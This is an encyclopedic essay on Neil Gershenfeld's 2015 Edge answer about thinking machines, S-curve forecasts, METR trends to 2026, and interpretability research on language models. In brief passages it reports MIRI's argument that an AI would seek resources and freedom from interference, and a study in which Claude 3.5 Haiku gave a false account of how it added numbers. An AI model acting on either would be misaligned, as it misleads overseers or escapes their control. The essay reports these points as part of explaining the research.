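# Neil Gershenfeld's 2015 Edge answer on machines that think

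## The answer, its author and the debate it entered

In January 2015 the website Edge published 186 short replies to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" One was *Yes, But* (2015), by Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist who directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In about 500 words he disagreed both with people who expected artificial intelligence (AI) to rescue humanity and with those who expected AI to destroy it. He thought that AI was following the usual growth curve of a new technology, that intelligence was probably a collection of good tricks with no secret behind them, and that the question of danger was sensible and needed detailed answers.

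### The 2015 question

The literary agent John Brockman ran Edge as an online salon for scientists, philosophers, artists and people from the technology industry. Each January he asked them all one question, posted the replies together and later turned them into a book. In 2006 he asked "What is your dangerous idea?" and in 2009 "What will change everything?"

Edge's page for its 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, lists 186 replies totalling 131,500 words. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives both 182 and 186, and the innovation blog IWB gave 191 in February. The figure of 191 may be the number of people, since four replies had more than one author and counting each co-author separately adds five names. The Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung was printing a selection of the replies by 16 January.

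Brockman picked the subject because the argument about AI had changed. Philosophers in the 1980s had disputed whether a computer could really think or be conscious, but by 2014 the dispute was about what such machines might do to people. His introduction mentions the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass humans in general intelligence. It also quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had made headlines in early December: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

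Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had been giving similar warnings, and Edge had already devoted a feature to them. In November 2014 the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, who had been thinking about news reports of Musk's and Hawking's comments, visited Brockman and talked for an hour. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the quasi-religious story people told about the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves. He thought the physical danger lay in the actuator, such as a cheap assassination drone, regardless of who or what was steering it. In a preface, Brockman again cited Bostrom's new book as part of the background and summed up one of its questions as whether artificial agents will "save or destroy us". He invited comments of up to 500 words. Gershenfeld was one of the eighteen people who sent one, so he had joined the debate two months before the annual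 question.

Four days after the feature appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The reply remarked that Bostrom's book seemed to have heavily informed Musk's and Hawking's statements, and complained that several commenters had misunderstood the worry. The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why a clever machine would want to depose its masters. MIRI answered that the machine needs no such ambition, because it will achieve almost any goal, even calculating digits of pi, better with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.

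The physicist Lee Smolin had thought the whole worry was extrapolated from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI denied that its case rested on exponential progress. It cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. It added that Bostrom and its own author put more weight on later dates than the scientists did.

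The January replies varied widely. Bostrom called for more research on controlling a superintelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", and the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli saw no chance of self-aware AI within a thousand years.

### Gershenfeld's work

Gershenfeld's background is in physics. According to his MIT CV, he took his first degree at Swarthmore College, worked as a technician at Bell Labs, finished a doctorate in applied physics at Cornell in 1990 and joined MIT in 1992 after three years as a junior fellow at Harvard. Some of his early work was on forecasting. He helped run a time-series prediction competition at the Santa Fe Institute and co-edited the resulting book, published in 1993. In 1998 he and two colleagues published an experimental demonstration of a quantum search algorithm.

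By then he was also putting computers into ordinary objects. He led the Physics and Media Group at MIT's Media Lab and co-directed a research consortium called Things That Think, in which the "things" were household goods. His 1999 book, *When Things Start to Think*, argues that people waste the microchip by confining it to a box on a desk, and that the real revolution will come when computers have all but vanished into the walls. Publishers Weekly's review mentions a coffee pot that recognises its owner's cup and pours the preferred brew. In 2004 he and two co-authors published an article in Scientific American called "The Internet of Things", the phrase now in general use for networked objects.

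The Center for Bits and Atoms continues this interest in the border between information (the bits) and matter (the atoms). Its main subject is digital fabrication, a term Gershenfeld uses in two senses. He explained both in *Digital Reality* (Gershenfeld, 2015), another piece for Edge, dated 23 January 2015, when the annual question was still in the news. In the sense he calls "casual", a computer controls a machine that makes something. MIT engineers did this in 1952 by connecting an early computer to a milling machine, and laser cutters and 3D printers do it today. In all of these, only the design is digital. The machine still cuts or squirts a continuous material, and the accuracy of the result depends on the machine's accuracy.

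In the "deep" sense, the material is digital too. It consists of discrete parts that fit together only in certain ways, like Lego bricks. A child can build a straight Lego tower without a ruler because the bricks determine the geometry, and the tower is more precise than the child's hand. The parts can also be taken apart and reused. Gershenfeld's model is the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from twenty kinds of amino acid. He puts its error rate at about one in 10,000, and that of DNA copying, which has an extra correction step, at one in 100 million.

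Gershenfeld takes the idea from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who showed how to send a message reliably over an unreliable line. The sender adds redundancy, and as long as the noise stays below a threshold, a linear increase in redundancy brings an exponential fall in errors. Suppose a line corrupts one bit in a hundred. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver goes with the majority, about three bits in 10,000 come out wrong. With five copies, about one in 100,000 does. If the line corrupts more than half of the bits, extra copies increase the errors. John von Neumann applied the same principle to computers, which can calculate reliably with unreliable components, and Gershenfeld wants to apply it to making things.

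Outside his field, Gershenfeld is best known for fab labs, which belong to the casual sense. They grew out of an MIT class, How to Make (Almost) Anything, that he had planned for about ten research students who needed to learn to use the centre's machines. Hundreds of people tried to get in, many with no technical training. In *Personal Fabrication*, an earlier Edge feature, he describes a sculptor who built a portable device that records a person's screams and plays them back later, and a student who made a web browser for parrots. He concluded that people wanted to make things for their own use that they could not buy.

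Gershenfeld's group set up the first fab lab when the US National Science Foundation, which funded the centre's research, had to show a social benefit. The group assembled two tons of equipment, worth about $100,000, that a community could use to cut, mill, print and cast things and to make circuit boards. Other places copied the lab. In January 2015 Gershenfeld counted about 400 fab labs, with as many again on the way, and said the number was doubling every year and a half.

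The number of fab labs did not keep growing at that rate, which would have produced nearly 40,000 by the end of 2024. The blogger Bill Kerr (2024), in *Fab Labs haven't been growing exponentially*, found just over 2,300 listed on the website of the Fab Foundation, which supports the network. Gershenfeld replied that his claim of exponential growth was historical and based on additions to the public list of labs. He said that a single number no longer meant much now that there were mini-labs, superlabs and biolabs, and that it was time to count results such as student outcomes and new businesses.

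### The answer, step by step

Gershenfeld opens with two extreme views of AI, as "either our salvation or damnation", and takes them as a sign that the debate will soon be irrelevant.

He then describes how disruptive technologies grow. They start as exponentials, doubling in equal intervals, and at first nobody notices because the numbers are small. Later the growth looks like a revolution, although it is still the same straight line on a log plot, where each step up the axis is a multiplication. Around that time limits usually set in, the curve bends into an S-shape (a sigmoid), and the extreme hopes and fears go away. He places the AI of 2015 at this stage. He says the growth had been in the size of the common-sense databases a program could search, the number of layers researchers could train, and the number of features a program could use to classify things.

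Next come the people missing from the debate, by whom he means those doing much of the important work. He gives three examples of it, all mathematical:

- Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from far fewer measurements than engineers used to think necessary, and the theory of random matrices explains when this works.
- Convex relaxation replaces a search too large to carry out with a smoother problem that a computer can solve, whose solution then guides the original search.
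- Kernel methods fit functions of very many variables by comparing data points with one another.

Gershenfeld thinks that advances of this kind are changing what it means to understand something.

His fourth step is that people raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Machines succeeded at chess by analysing more moves, at the quiz show Jeopardy! by storing more facts, and at translation by drawing on more examples. He infers that AI probably has no secret, and that intelligence, like much else in biology, is "a collection of really good hacks", meaning specific tricks that work.

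He extends the point to consciousness. He writes that treating it as what makes humans unique is vanity, since studies of animals suggest that self-awareness evolved gradually. In his view, anyone who accepts a mechanistic explanation for the rest of life has no reason to exempt consciousness.

People have long lived in symbiosis with machines for thinking. Gershenfeld's own research depends on tools that help him perceive, remember, reflect and communicate. He compares asking whether these tools are intelligent to asking how he knows that he exists, a question he finds amusing as philosophy but impossible to test.

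He discusses danger only at the end. He thinks it is prudent to ask about it, as with any technology. But he argues that from steam trains and gunpowder to nuclear power and biotechnology, people have always been "simultaneously doomed and about to be saved", and that the details mattered more each time than a yes-or-no answer. He expects the same of AI.

Gershenfeld does not mention bodies, robots or fabrication in the answer, although these are his main subjects. He published work on a self-folding chain of small robotic modules in 2012 and on the robotic assembly of structures from discrete parts in 2015.

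The answer is titled "Yes, But" on Edge. In *What to Think About Machines That Think*, it is titled "Really Good Hacks", according to the table of contents in Perlego's e-book edition. Brockman (2015) edited the book, a 576-page collection of the replies that HarperCollins published in October 2015.

No known publication responds specifically to Gershenfeld's answer. The closest is MIRI's late 2015 post *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, which reprints passages from 32 of the essays without commenting on them. The selection was meant to feature computer scientists and software engineers, but it includes Gershenfeld, a physicist. MIRI kept his paragraphs on the growth curve and on danger but cut the one about hacks.

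## AI progress as an exponential that levels off

Gershenfeld's argument for calm depends on the S-shaped growth curve he described. The early part of the curve follows from simple arithmetic, since steady doubling looks slow at first and sudden later. But he offered no data for his claims that limits tend to arrive just when the public starts paying attention and that people then calm down.

### The logistic curve

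The standard formula for growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the size of the growing quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, t₀ is the time when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. While N is far below K, the curve is nearly exponential. The growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling, so it is 90% of the initial rate when N is a tenth of K and 50% when N is half of K.

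Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, which makes r about 0.69. Its size then depends on the ceiling as follows:

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | about 31,700 |
| 20 | 999 | about 512,000 |

One ceiling is a thousand times the other, but after six years the two quantities differ by 6%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By year ten the difference is obvious, but the quantity with the lower ceiling is already more than halfway to it.

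The formula has no point at which growth "explodes". People notice a technology when it gets big enough to matter to them, and that size need not be related to the ceiling K. Gershenfeld's rule of thumb makes sense for consumer products, where the two are related. If people start talking about a gadget when one household in ten owns it, only three or four doublings remain before every household does. The ability of computer programs has no such fixed total, so public excitement about AI is a poor guide to how much growth is left.

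### Why early data hide the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examined why forecasts based on S-curves so often fail. They separate the process that drives growth from the damping that slows it near the ceiling. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth but almost none about the damping. In one example, the damping begins only when the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. In another, two simulated epidemics have the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because most of the population differs in immunity and incubation period from the small group that drove the early cases.

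When forecasters fit an S-curve to incomplete data, the turning point tends to come out close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the damping sets in early. They cite the geologist M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A July 2020 paper forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but within fourteen months the real number was at least ten times as high.

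Knowledge from outside the data helps in estimating where growth will level off. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are. Sandberg and colleagues simulated growth with a true ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy early points, repeating the exercise 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the researchers also had to infer the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Any single estimate was much less certain than those averages.

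Gershenfeld concluded that the bend in AI progress is happening about now. Fitting a curve that levels off tends to give the same result, though he did not fit one.

With his own fab labs he made the opposite mistake. At the rate he gave in January 2015, the 400 or so labs would have grown to about 2,850 by April 2019. In a talk that month, he put the number at about 1,500 but still described it as doubling every year and a half (Gershenfeld, 2019, *Transcript of Professor Neil Gershenfeld’s Talk at AI World Society Summit*). His two counts imply a doubling time of more than two years. Bill Kerr found just over 2,300 labs in 2024, which implies much slower growth after 2019. The fab lab counts support Gershenfeld's point that exponentials level off, but they also show that someone close to the data can miss the slowdown.

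### AI since 2015

The number of layers in neural networks, one of the quantities Gershenfeld listed in 2015, did level off. Microsoft researchers trained an image-recognition network with 152 layers that December, while OpenAI's much larger language model GPT-3, from 2020, had 96. AI kept improving as developers increased other quantities.

The most important of these was computation. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes the figure in its title, which is about a fivefold increase each year, from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. According to the same index, the datasets for language models double every eight months and the electrical power for training doubles every year.

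The research group Epoch AI tracks the supply of chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is slower than during a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to 2.5 times a year too, but it would still be exponential, with no sign of a ceiling.

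METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a widely used record of what AI can do with this computation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. It does not measure how long the system itself works.

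In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. METR published its next major update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If the time horizon were nearing a ceiling, its doubling time should be getting longer, but it has shortened. METR rejects an S-curve for its data because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings, the problem Sandberg and colleagues describe.

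The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's log plot need not mean that ability is growing at a steady rate.

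METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend.

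*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress may therefore level off at different times for different kinds of work, but these results don't show that AI was near a general ceiling in 2015.

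People who made explicit forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the error Gershenfeld described. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published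 an AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

Todd partly blames the kind of mistake Gershenfeld described in 2015. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a log scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Ajeya Cotra of METR was also too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

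The economy has changed less than AI has. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on total output or employment by now, and there have been none. Anyone who in 2015 expected AI to transform the economy within a decade was wrong, which is a point in Gershenfeld's favour. But Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which set off new fears of AI systems improving themselves.

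### When the limit comes, and how high it is

Even if AI progress is certain to follow an S-curve, Gershenfeld's conclusion depends on two further facts. One is when the curve bends, which is hard to predict from its early part, as the worked example shows. AI has grown rapidly for more than a decade since he wrote.

The other is the height of the ceiling, which Gershenfeld does not estimate. A bend in the curve dispels the extreme hopes and fears only if growth stops below the level that would justify them. An epidemic that infects everybody also follows an S-curve, because it levels off when nobody is left to infect. AI could level off well above human ability or well below it, and someone who worries about AI that outperforms people at everything can accept that progress follows an S-curve and still want to know which.

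On timing, Gershenfeld can fairly reply that every physical growth process meets limits, that he said only that they "usually" arrive around the time of the apparent revolution, and that he gave no date for the levelling off. Anthropic's spending on computing supports his general point about limits. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the US economy, so spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long.

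Some of the people who expect the fastest progress agree. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Before accounting for AI speeding up its own development, they expect progress to slow as growth in training compute and the research workforce slows.

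Gershenfeld is very likely right that the present growth in resources will end. But without a date or a ceiling, that prediction is compatible with almost any future, including the ones he dismissed. His one claim about timing, that AI was going through the process "now", has not held up.

### Three techniques and the role of scale

Gershenfeld credits much of AI's progress to three mathematical techniques. Compressed sensing works on signals that are mostly zeros, or that can be re-described so that they are. For example, a signal might consist of 1,000 numbers, only 10 of them non-zero, and nobody knows which. About a hundred measurements, each a random mixture of all the numbers, are usually enough to recover the whole signal, because a computer can search for the simplest signal that fits them. Random matrix theory explains why two different simple signals almost never produce the same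 measurements.

Convex relaxation is a way to solve problems that have too many possible combinations to check. A hundred yes-or-no decisions, for example, allow about 10³⁰. Relaxation lets each decision take any value between 0 and 1. The new problem is convex, so a computer improving its solution step by step cannot get stuck on one that is only locally best. It can find the optimum quickly and then round the values back to yes or no, which often gives a good answer to the original problem. In *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, Gershenfeld (2019) pictures the yes-or-no combinations as the corners of a many-dimensional cube and the relaxed method as a route through its interior. A chip company that came out of his lab implemented the same method in analog circuits.

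Kernel methods make a prediction about a new case from its similarity to known cases. A formula for similarity can replace comparing an enormous number of features one by one, so the computer never has to list them. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since a full table of similarities for a million examples has a trillion entries.

None of these techniques became the main basis of AI. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and Todd attributes their recent progress to four things: training on huge amounts of data, reinforcement learning (in which a system practises and is rewarded for good results), more computation while answering, and software that lets a model act in many steps. A kernel method uses a measure of similarity chosen in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own way of representing the data. In *Morphogenesis*, Gershenfeld himself said that the real progress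 in machine learning was in learning representations.

By then he also explained the boom differently. In both of his 2019 talks he attributed it to scaling, as networks collected more data, larger memories stored it and faster processors worked through it. He thought the details of deep-learning architectures mattered little, since many approaches worked equally well, and he called the obsession with them a "cargo cult".

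This view has held up much better than the three techniques. Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and more than twenty times that in a single quarter of 2026. But architecture mattered more than Gershenfeld allowed. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It suits scaling because many processors can share the training. In 2023 Gershenfeld himself gave an architectural reason for the success of deep networks, which is that a network with few layers may need to be exponentially larger to compute the same function.

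Training methods mattered too. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well there because a computer can check the answers. METR's doubling time also shortened while chip sales were growing more slowly than in 2023, which suggests that developers were getting more out of each chip.

### The saturation forecast of 2023

In the 2019 talks, Gershenfeld described AI's history as about five cycles of boom and bust, with the fifth then in its boom. People decided that AI would solve everything, then that it had failed, and the cycle repeated. Throughout, he said, processors, memory and networks had improved year after year, and the largest computers had caught up with the brain in operations per second. In his 2015 answer, a technology has a single exponential, and the excitement ends when it levels off. In the 2019 version, the excitement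 comes and goes several times while the exponential continues, so a bust is weak evidence that the growth has reached a limit.

He also discussed Moore's law in the April talk. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, plotted five data points, saw that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling, and projected that this would continue for ten more years. Gershenfeld said this projection "was wrong", because the doubling lasted fifty years. At one doubling every two years, the number grows 32-fold in ten years and 33-million-fold in fifty. He credited the longer run with the digital revolution, so this exponential changed the world before it reached its limits.

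Four years later he made a forecast like Moore's. In *Neil Gershenfeld*, a May 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he would "go out on a limb" and predict that the current phase of AI, which he still counted as the fifth cycle, was ending. He said AI was exploding, but one could already see how it would saturate. He expected computers to take over another set of tasks that people had thought computers couldn't do. People would then move the goalposts and carry on thinking, as they had carried on playing chess. He thought the big development still to come was AI with a body.

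He may have meant mainly that the excitement would fade, since he called the growth in computing power steady in the same interview. As a forecast about what AI can do, his claim was wrong for at least the next three and a half years. At METR's rate since 2023, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled nearly ten times between the interview and November 2026, or grew roughly 800-fold. All four of Todd's drivers were still working in October 2026.

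## Intelligence as a collection of hacks, and the body the answer leaves out

Gershenfeld's claim that intelligence is a collection of hacks could be right even though his timing was wrong, because the claim is about what intelligence consists of. He supported it with AI's successes at chess, Jeopardy! and translation.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and IBM's Watson won at Jeopardy! in 2011 using about 200 million pages of stored text. Gershenfeld concluded from such cases that AI probably has no secret.

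The examples do not fully support the claim that intelligence is a collection of hacks. Deep Blue could not answer quiz questions and Watson could not play chess, but the existence of three programs built for separate tasks does not rule out a general method that could handle them all. A person can learn chess, trivia and French with the same brain, and the three programs do not show how.

Raising the standard after a machine has met it, which Gershenfeld called moving the goalposts, can also be reasonable. People took chess as a sign of intelligence because a person who plays it well can usually do other difficult things. Deep Blue showed that this link doesn't hold for machines, so chess stopped being good evidence.

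The examples also don't fit the word "hack" very well. More moves, more facts and more examples are all increases in scale, which sounds more like a general method than a collection of hacks. Language models allow a better test, because a single network, trained mainly by predicting text, can answer quiz questions, translate and do arithmetic, and researchers can look inside it to see how.

### Tricks inside neural networks

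In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. The models had to answer in a single token (the unit of text a model reads and writes), with no written working. They might have learned a general method, like children's column arithmetic, or memorised a huge number of answers.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran a problem through a model but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer less likely, the component was important. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the components found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each layer that produces the answer, the model needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total.

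Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single neuron can solve 226 − 68, but many make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

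This is very close to what Gershenfeld meant by a collection of hacks, but it covers only one skill. The set-up also discouraged the school method of working digit by digit, because the models read a number such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read each digit separately might work differently, and that their own categories of rules reflect patterns humans can recognise.

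*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network discovers the deeper structure behind its data. Its model case was the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², which relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them. The law also applies to many problems besides orbits.

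The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the forces acting on planets, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions of other forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

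Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules, which supports Gershenfeld. But the test put the network at a disadvantage. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's rules were enough to predict every position, and the original training did not reward finding forces. The researchers got equally poor results with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but Kepler's rules are enough for two bodies as well.

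A smaller trial used three commercial models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. For each of five solar systems, the researchers supplied 450 positions and 10 of the forces, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining forces were poor. Five solar systems is a small sample, and the best models are now much stronger.

The same study found a mixture of tricks and reusable knowledge in networks trained on the board game Othello, which chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but its version often allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept roughly as much of the board as it needed for the next move. Learning Othello also helped with new questions. After further training, one network could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time,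 compared with 75% for a network of the same design that had not first learned the game.

### Parts with wider uses

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found more general mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the results by changing the same features' activity in the real model.

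The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a phrase about Dallas, the swap would not have changed its answer in this way. The researchers did find, however, that such a shortcut operated alongside the two-step reasoning.

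Claude 3.5 Haiku also used many of the same features in different languages. When it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features that the researchers had classed as multilingual were active in all three. Its features overlapped more between languages than a smaller model's did, which suggests that larger models may be more general.

In rhyming poems, the model often selected a rhyme before it began the line. The researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the second line ended with the corresponding word.

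The model's method of addition looks like a hack. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the total is near 92, while another works like a table in which 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which it had not done.

But the model uses this hack widely. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The same feature helped predict the end of an observation period in a table of astronomical measurements.

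Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. It gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples show that general mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

Whether this supports Gershenfeld depends on what he meant by having no secret. If he meant that a finished mind contains many special-purpose parts, the arithmetic results support him, though some parts have very wide uses. If he meant that no general principle produces intelligence, language models are evidence against him, because one general training method produced the subtraction rules, the shared concept of smallness and the planned rhymes.

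Lindsey and colleagues draw a parallel with evolution, which has simple principles but produces intricate organisms. Gershenfeld also appealed to biology, but the comparison doesn't help him much, because discovering natural selection was about as close as science gets to finding a secret. Living things may be full of hacks, but natural selection is a general principle that explains where the hacks come from.

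### Consciousness and the testing of minds

Gershenfeld takes a similar view of consciousness. He wrote that self-awareness "can be falsified in a number of other species", presumably meaning that scientists can test for it. In the best-known test, an experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then tries to remove the mark from its own body, it seems to understand that the reflection is its own.

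Chimpanzees passed this test in 1970. In 2022, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, passes too. They put a brown mark on the throats of 14 fish, and all 14 scraped it, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks had no such effect.

The main criticism is that a brown spot looks like a parasite. Cleaner wrasse eat the parasites on other fish, so they may be reacting to apparent food or infection without any sense of self. However, the researchers found that the wrasse did not scrape themselves when they saw the same mark on another fish. If the fish do recognise themselves, self-awareness may well have evolved gradually, as Gershenfeld thinks. But Kohda and colleagues accept that the mirror test may not measure self-awareness.

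Even a perfect test of self-recognition would not show whether an animal has experiences, and many philosophers use "consciousness" to mean having experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued since the 1990s that a full account of what the brain does would still not explain why experience accompanies it. Gershenfeld appeals to the success of mechanistic explanation elsewhere in biology. That success is a good reason to look for a mechanism, but it doesn't prove that a mechanism will be enough to explain consciousness.

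On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Gershenfeld called the question of whether a large language model is conscious "silly". He reasoned that biology is full of hacks that work, and he knew of no evidence for anything deeper in the brain. He also rejected quantum explanations of consciousness. He had once managed a US defence research programme on quantum biology, and he accepted that organisms use special quantum effects in a few processes, such as converting light into energy, but he knew of no evidence for such effects in thinking.

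This is a reasonable argument against a special ingredient that only brains have, but it doesn't make the question silly. If consciousness comes from certain hacks, someone can sensibly ask whether a language model has those hacks or others that do the same job.

Gershenfeld claims that nobody can test machines for intelligence, yet he thinks scientists can test animals for self-awareness, which is at least as hard to observe. Intelligence becomes testable once somebody defines it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined it as efficiency at learning new skills. He argued that developers can make a system skilled at any known task with enough data or computation, as they did with Jeopardy! and chess.

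Chollet's test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of them, but by December 2024 o3 was solving about 76%. The test measures the ability to cope with a task that nobody had prepared the machine for, which people found lacking in Deep Blue, but a high score doesn't prove that a machine has an inner life.

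### The missing body

In other talks, Gershenfeld argues that people who think about AI pay too little attention to the physical world. He traces this to the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computing, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing the symbols stored there. In *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, Gershenfeld called the separation of head and tape a fundamental mistake. In physics, a patch of space both stores information and interacts with other patches, so there is no separate head.

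The mathematician John von Neumann carried this separation into the design of an early computer, and most computers still keep memory apart from the processor. Gershenfeld estimated that about half of a laptop's work is moving data between the two. The computer designer Danny Hillis, who was at the same meeting, added that standard ways of analysing programs account for storing a bit but not for moving it, even though moving bits uses most of the power in large computers.

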